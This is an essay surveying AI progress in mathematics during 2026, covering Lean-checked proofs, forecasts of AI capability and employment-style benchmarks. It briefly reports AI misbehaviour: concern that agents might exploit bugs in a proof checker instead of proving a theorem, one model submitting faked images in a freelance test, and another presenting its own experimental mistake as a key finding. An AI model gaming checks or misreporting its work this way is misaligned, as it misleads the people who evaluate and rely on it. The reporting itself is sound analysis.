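Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are too many steps to check by hand, so people use software such as Lean. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks every step and rejects the proof if any does not follow from the rules.

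Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, where a number is even if it is twice a whole number. They can write the two numbers as 2*k* and 2*m*. The sum is 2(*k* + *m*), which is even because *k* + *m* is whole. Lean can check this proof. But if they carelessly defined an even number as twice any fraction, then 3 would be even, because it is twice 3/2, and Lean would accept a proof that every whole number is even. Lean's kernel guarantees that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but people still have to make sure that the definitions mean what they should.

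Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a real example. It states Fermat's Last Theorem as saying that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any machine-written proof:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people care about?
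2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that exact statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Answering the first question can take a lot of work. Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and as of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

The fourth question, raised as a joke in 2019, is whether an AI agent would exploit a bug in the proof checker instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that people began to worry about this in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs, including some in Lean's kernel. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unprompted. The remedy is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different people, because such checkers are unlikely to share a bug.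 Breitner's own checker, con-leche, also has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

A correct formal proof can also accompany a faulty written one. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI released in September. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written argument. The theorem is still proved, but the Lean proof does not show that the written argument is correct.

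### The first research results

The early discoveries were modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025. The system slightly improved the best known solution to 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said an expert might have obtained any single result with a few months' work. By May 2026 an agent that checked its steps in Lean had solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026).

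The pace then increased sharply. In September, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem completed a list of 100 formalisation challenges that had stood for 20 years, as Xena's *FLT* (2026) reported. The work translated existing mathematics into formal form, since Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor had proved the theorem in the 1990s. In the same month, OpenAI produced a proof of a new result, on Navier–Stokes. It was only the second solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, which also reported rumours among mathematicians about the proof's origins. OpenAI denied all the allegations. Such disputes matter because access to people's unpublished ideas about an open problem is the closest equivalent to seeing a leaked answer.

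In October OpenAI released 722 papers at once. Buzzard found that about 45% came with some Lean code, but that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did. Three of the papers, none with Lean code, have been retracted by their authors because of a sign error. A week after the release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), a group of Lean experts, wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems".

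### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, would limit how wrong that estimate can be. Formally, it is the conjecture that the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero only at points on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the estimate for primes below *x* is off by less than √*x* × ln(*x*) / 8π once *x* is at least 2,657. For a trillion, that is an error of at most about 1.1 million out of nearly 38 billion primes, or 0.003%.

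In August 2026 an internal version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. But it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

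Fifteen weeks later, on 20 November, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He had wanted to solve the problem since his student days. By his account, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres cites a report that the proof took months of repeated work with expert guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

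Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct on all four of Buzzard's questions. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the result. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers accepted it. Rubinstein (2026) also found in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

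On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had not used AI. Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

Understanding the accepted proof takes longer than checking it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted proofs by how well people had "digested" them and put this one last. Within five days, however, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. According to Radar Digital's *Riemann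 hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not yet recognised the proof as of late November.

### Two counterexamples in December

The invariant subspace problem is about operators, which are rules that transform the points of a space in a regular way. In a space with complex numbers as coordinates and finitely many dimensions (at least two), every operator keeps the points of some smaller flat slice within that slice. The slice might be a line that the operator only stretches or turns, for instance. The question was whether this is also true in a Hilbert space, the most familiar kind of infinite-dimensional space, whose points can be written as endless lists of numbers.

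The operator that moves every number in a list one place to the right and puts a 0 in front maps no line into itself. But it turns any list that begins with 0 into another such list, so those lists form a slice of the required kind. On 2 December Anthropic published an operator that has no such slice apart from the whole space and the single point at zero, so the answer to the question is no.

An internal Claude model found the construction, and Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the Lean proof, which passed three separate checkers. The audit also confirmed that the statement was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians had known of counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces for decades, so a proof about those would not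 have been new.

Two days later OpenAI's internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture said that any smooth four-dimensional space that can be continuously stretched into a sphere can also be turned into one smoothly. A counterexample, called an exotic sphere, is itself smooth, but every way of matching its points with those of the ordinary sphere creates a crease. John Milnor had found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) explains that Michael Freedman had settled the continuous version in four dimensions in 1982, but the smooth version remained open.

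OpenAI presented the work in six papers, which total about 465 pages by the count in 杨's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (2026). The papers take two routes. One uses tools called lasagna modules, which Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich, so people supplied an important part of the theory (Morrison, 2026, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*). The Lean proof follows the other route, which counts solutions to equations from physics. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, while the papers argue that there are infinitely many. One is enough to disprove the conjecture. Morrison has started a public project to write the lasagna route in Lean as well.

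### Did the contests predict this?

AI went from a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis in 28 months. People who took the 2024 and 2025 medals as a sign that machines would soon do research were right. If the medals had come from practice on a narrow type of puzzle, progress should have stalled at problems with no known solution. The results in mathematics are therefore evidence against the view that systems learn to pass a test without gaining the ability it is meant to measure.

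This does not show that training for contests caused the discoveries. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's gold-level systems of 2025 were general language models, and the same improvements may have raised both their scores and their research ability. The medals also could not indicate which systems would make discoveries, since several companies reached gold within months of one another. The public hears mainly about successes, so AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems are valuable partly because they include the eight where it fell short. If Anthropic and OpenAI published similar results for every open problem their models attempted, readers could see how reliably the models solve such problems.

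Contests also leave out much of what mathematicians do. Olympiad students know that every problem has a solution they can find with tools they have studied, and they do not choose the problems. People also posed the three famous problems of November and December, all many decades ago. The ability that carried over from the contests was proving or refuting a given statement, which is a central part of mathematics.

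### The advantage of automatic checking

There is good reason to doubt that other fields will follow so quickly, since they may lack a checker as reliable as those for mathematical proofs. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only one of every thousand attempts. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which a reliable checker can identify. Without a checker, somebody has to search 5,000 plausible arguments for about five good ones. The checker can also be used to reward a model for correct proofs during training, as DeepMind did with AlphaProof. It also lets strangers accept a proof that nobody has read, which is how a theorem with a 17-million-line proof became established in a day.

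A doctor cannot try 5,000 treatments on a patient and keep the one that works. The study by Alaa and colleagues found that high scores on medical exams did not predict how well earlier models handled real patient records. Programming falls between mathematics and medicine, because a computer can test a program immediately, but the faults in SWE-bench show how often those tests pass incorrect code or fail correct code.

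Automatic checking cannot be the full explanation, though. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's models reached gold level in 2025 with proofs in English, not Lean, and Alpöge's judgement mattered for months before there was anything complete to check. So some of the ability might well carry over to work with weaker checks. Even within mathematics, Lean can check whether a theorem is true but not whether it is worth proving. A new prize for a machine that poses an important problem would need a panel of mathematicians to decide what counts as important, the same difficulty Bledsoe's committee faced in 1988.

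## How predictions on both sides turned out

People who treat a challenge as a milestone usually predict both when a machine will meet it and what will follow. A forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about the other, so the two predictions need separate scores.

### Ten years from 1957

Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years in a November 1957 talk, which he and Allen Newell published in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces the predictions.

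| Prediction | When it came true | Years late |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1997, counting Deep Blue's win over the champion | 30 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1996 if the Robbins conjecture was important enough, otherwise 2026 | 29 or 59 |
| A computer writes music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Arguably the 1990s | About 30 |
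| Most theories in psychology take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them | Not yet | 59 so far |

Whether the music prediction came true depends on who counts as a critic. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach and two imitations, one by a music professor and one by David Cope's program EMI. The listeners took EMI's piece for the real Bach and the professor's for the computer's. But they were not critics, and EMI had recombined patterns from Bach's own music.

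The psychology prediction is hard to score because its second half is loosely worded. Psychologists borrowed the language of computing and now talk about how people store, retrieve and process information, but most of their theories are still not about programs.

Simon and Newell's chess prediction came true about thirty years late. Simon had also told his audience that machines could already think, learn and create, and that the range of problems they could handle would grow to match that of the human mind. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, the mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to use such words about machines without carefully stating what they meant. Simon and Newell defended their wording, but Bellman's complaint has held up, because success at chess brought very little of the broader ability Simon had described.

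### The sceptics' record

In his 1965 paper, two years before Simon's deadline for a computer chess champion, Dreyfus remarked that no program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of his day, which was true, and he was right that there would be no computer champion by 1967. But anyone who read his remark as a limit on what computers could do was proved wrong within two years.

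In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and would not play only chess. Asked for a game, it might reply, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Deep Blue refuted this 18 years later. Hofstadter gave no date, so his only error was to assume, as Simon and Newell had, that winning at chess required general intelligence. Simon and Newell concluded from this that general intelligence was near, while Hofstadter concluded that a program able to beat everyone at chess was far off.

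In June 2022 Hofstadter described in *The Economist* how he and David Bender had tested the language model GPT-3 with nonsensical questions. When they asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it answered toast and fruit. When they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, it gave a date. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 was clueless about being clueless. Within days *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that the model could pick out such questions if its instructions said it could call them nonsense. GPT-4, released nine months later, usually pointed out the false premise without such instructions. In 2023 Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing.

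His examples correctly showed how GPT-3 behaved by default, but they were poor evidence about what it could recognise and worse evidence about its successors. The AI researcher Yann LeCun took a larger risk that January by extending a reasonable complaint about one model to all models trained on text. He said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move.

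### The Illusion of Thinking

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, made a more careful case. They tested reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, on puzzles they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

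The models solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles with few disks, but their accuracy fell to zero by about ten disks. As they approached that point, they wrote shorter reasoning, although they had room for more. Even giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle hardly helped. Gary Marcus asked in a headline whether this was a "knockout blow" for language models.

Accuracy can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of reasoning. If a model makes each move correctly 99.5% of the time, whatever the size of the tower, it will complete the 31 moves for five disks 86% of the time, the 127 moves for seven disks 53% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks less than 1% of the time. A person working without notes might do no better. Accumulated errors do not explain all of the Apple results, however, because one model could solve five disks but failed a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11 moves.

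The best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, was partly a joke by Alex Lawsen, who listed the language model Claude Opus as an author. Its two serious points were that the longest solutions would not fit within the models' output limit, and that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles were impossible, so the researchers had marked models as failing when no answer existed. The output limit is a good explanation for failures at 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, but a poor one for failures at ten. A Spanish team reran the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models still had trouble at around eight disks, but they solved very large river crossings once the team removed the impossible ones.

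That November, researchers at Cognizant solved a tower of 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. Their software gave a language model the procedure, asked it for one move at a time and held a vote on each. This supports the view that the models' problem was reliability over many steps, but it does not show that one model could have kept track of the whole puzzle.

The Apple researchers found a real weakness in the models of early 2025. Readers who took it as a fixed limit on how hard a problem such models could solve misinterpreted the finding, since general-purpose models were producing proofs of famous open problems the following year.

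### Forecasters who gave numbers

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of scores on MMLU and on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The table compares what happened with those forecasts and with three from a 2016 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues.

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted | Outcome |
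|---|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score by June 2022 | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best MMLU score by June 2022 | 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Matching the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2016 | About 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely proving theorems fit for top journals | 2016 | About 2059 | Arguably 2026 |
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | About 2022 | Missed |

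The forecasters did not expect MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025. Google's Minerva passed that mark three years early by producing many answers to each problem and choosing the most common one. The forecasters also overestimated progress on making image classifiers resist deliberate interference. The surveyed researchers predicted success in mathematics decades too late and success in laundry too early. These errors of timing fit Moravec's observation that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse.

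Surveys are even less reliable when their questions cover everything at once. In their 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task. The combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The 50% date for when machines could fully automate every occupation was 2116. A machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap means that the wording influenced the answers more than any evidence about AI did.

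Metaculus tried to avoid vague wording by building a question out of existing challenges. Its "weakly general AI" has to be a single system that can:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal in Loebner's contest
- score 90% on WinoGrande or a similar test
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten such exams
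- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

During 2022 the forecasters' median date moved from the early 2040s to the late 2020s. The question's four parts now look dated. A specialised system passed 90% on WinoGrande in 2021, GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, and Loebner's contest no longer runs. The limit on practice exams is nearly impossible to check for a model trained on much of the web. Precise conditions made the question easier to forecast, but its answer may depend on whether anyone tests a modern model on a 1984 video game.

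Short-range forecasts fail too. *2025 in AI predictions* scores a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but a later OpenAI model solved one nine months after the deadline. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. He was wrong about the date and the company. His definition has held up even less well, because machines have since formalised far harder proofs and people still disagree about whether AGI exists.

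It is better to attach probabilities to several outcomes. *hurtling through 2026* gives two predictions for the year in each of five areas, an easier one with an 80% chance of coming true and a harder one with a 20% chance. If the probabilities are right, about four of the five easier predictions and one of the five harder ones should come true. Even then, a prediction about publishing in a mathematics journal seemed "clearly" settled but turned out to be ambiguous when the forecaster scored it.

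### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The terms of Marcus and Brundage's bet draw on two of Marcus's essays, one about AGI and one about matching leading humans, which is why the tasks range from following a film to winning an Oscar. The judges have not ruled, so the table gives only an interpretation of the evidence as of December 2026.

| Task | How it stands |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and summarise it without spoilers | Open; no agreed test |
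| Answer questions about the plot and characters of a new novel | Probably within reach |
| Write engaging short biographies without obvious inventions | Open; depends on how many errors the judges allow |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Strong evidence from ARC-AGI-3, but its games are small |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Open; software can at least check that the cases exist |
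| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Open; "bug-free" is a very high bar |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | No widely accepted example |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | No widely accepted example |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable, from the 2026 results in mathematics |
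| Turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check | Close, after Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups |

The evidence on games comes from two results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the commercial strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But *Slay the Spire* is years old, and the bet requires new games.

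Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. If the judges decide that AI has written neither a book nor a screenplay of prize-winning quality, it must do all eight of the others, including the bug-free code. Different systems may do different tasks, which helps Brundage. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would manage more than four by the end of 2025.

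Brundage stands to lose ten times what Marcus does, so the bet is fair to him only if he has at least a 91% chance of winning (10 in 11), while Marcus needs only a better than 9% chance. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. The site's forecasts were 99% for AI reliably answering questions about a novel before 2030 and 90% for converting proofs. A win for Marcus would therefore be weak evidence that progress had been slow. If machines do seven tasks and he wins, the result will depend on one verdict about bugs, jokes or prose.

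### The employment test

Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Nils Nilsson, another founder of AI research, proposed in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005) replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which programs have to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do. He would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably.

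Nilsson's test avoids the usual argument about surrogates because the task itself is what people care about. It also has no single day on which somebody wins. Nobody has measured his fraction across the whole economy, but three newer measures each cover part of it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. It fits a curve to a model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, called its time horizon. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes people *t* hours is

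1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 40 hours and a *β* of 1, a model would complete 80% of 10-hour tasks, 50% of 40-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks. A horizon of 40 hours therefore does not mean that a model can be trusted with a week's work.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. By March, as she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, up from about five for the previous model. In November, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026)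 reported METR's latest finding that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time has fallen to 3.6 months. Horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the older rate. A working week is about 40 hours, so the longest horizon had reached the top of Cotra's range weeks before the end of the year, although METR had also changed its tasks by then.

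The estimates for long tasks are rough. In January METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Cotra's figure of 12 hours could plausibly have been anything from 5 to 66. The title of the November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the relevant abilities as both improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

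That update also tested judgement, and models did much worse. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has an automatic checker like those for code and mathematics.

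### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to animation, that together took professionals more than 6,000 hours and are worth over $140,000. The score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the machine's work at least as good as the professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

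The best score was 2.5% at launch in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached about 16% in July 2026, and *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. At launch, models had already won olympiad gold medals and passed professional exams, and a sceptic could fairly have said that none of this carried over to paid work. A prediction that this would remain true would have been wrong within 13 months. The score doubled about every three months, but it cannot double twice more without exceeding 100%.

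Fable 5's result was partly due to the harness. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the July tests added a second agent, which inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other models had $50. The same article reports that AI judges could not replace human ones. They overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold, and in one case it submitted faked images of a 3D model, which the judges could have discovered only by opening the 3D file.

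The index also shows that a time horizon is a poor predictor of performance on other kinds of work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Under the simplified formula above, a model with a 40-hour horizon should complete a project of that length about 78% of the time, but Astra completed 20.8% of the set. 新智元 reports that the time people needed did not predict which projects were hard for AI. Length is a reasonable guide to difficulty in software, where METR developed the measure. In video or architecture, even a short job may require a model to inspect its own work and recognize that it is bad.

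Even a perfect score would not meet Nilsson's test. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects are well defined and mostly self-contained. An employee also has to find out what the client wants, notice when the plan is wrong and deal with colleagues.

### Work at Epoch

Epoch AI has come closest to running the employment test at a real employer, using its own work. Its staff gave six models 11 tasks of the kind they do themselves, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, short of the 100% needed to delegate a task safely.

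Despite the score of 65%, a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of the tasks. In one experiment, Astra set the length limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Catching an error like that can take more work than the model saves, since somebody has to understand the whole experiment. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test with six models, including the two that lead Epoch's own capabilities index, and none met the standard for an employee.

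This verdict is a little too harsh. Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The chart task would count as a success in Nilsson's fraction. Epoch could show such progress by reporting the retired tasks beside the current ones.

The same model can therefore look very different under different definitions of AGI. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, where AGI means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer. He acknowledges that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. Benchmark scores did predict that models would do useful work, and they did so sooner than many sceptics expected. But people who took the scores to mean that machines could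 take over whole jobs made the same kind of mistake that Simon and Newell made about chess.
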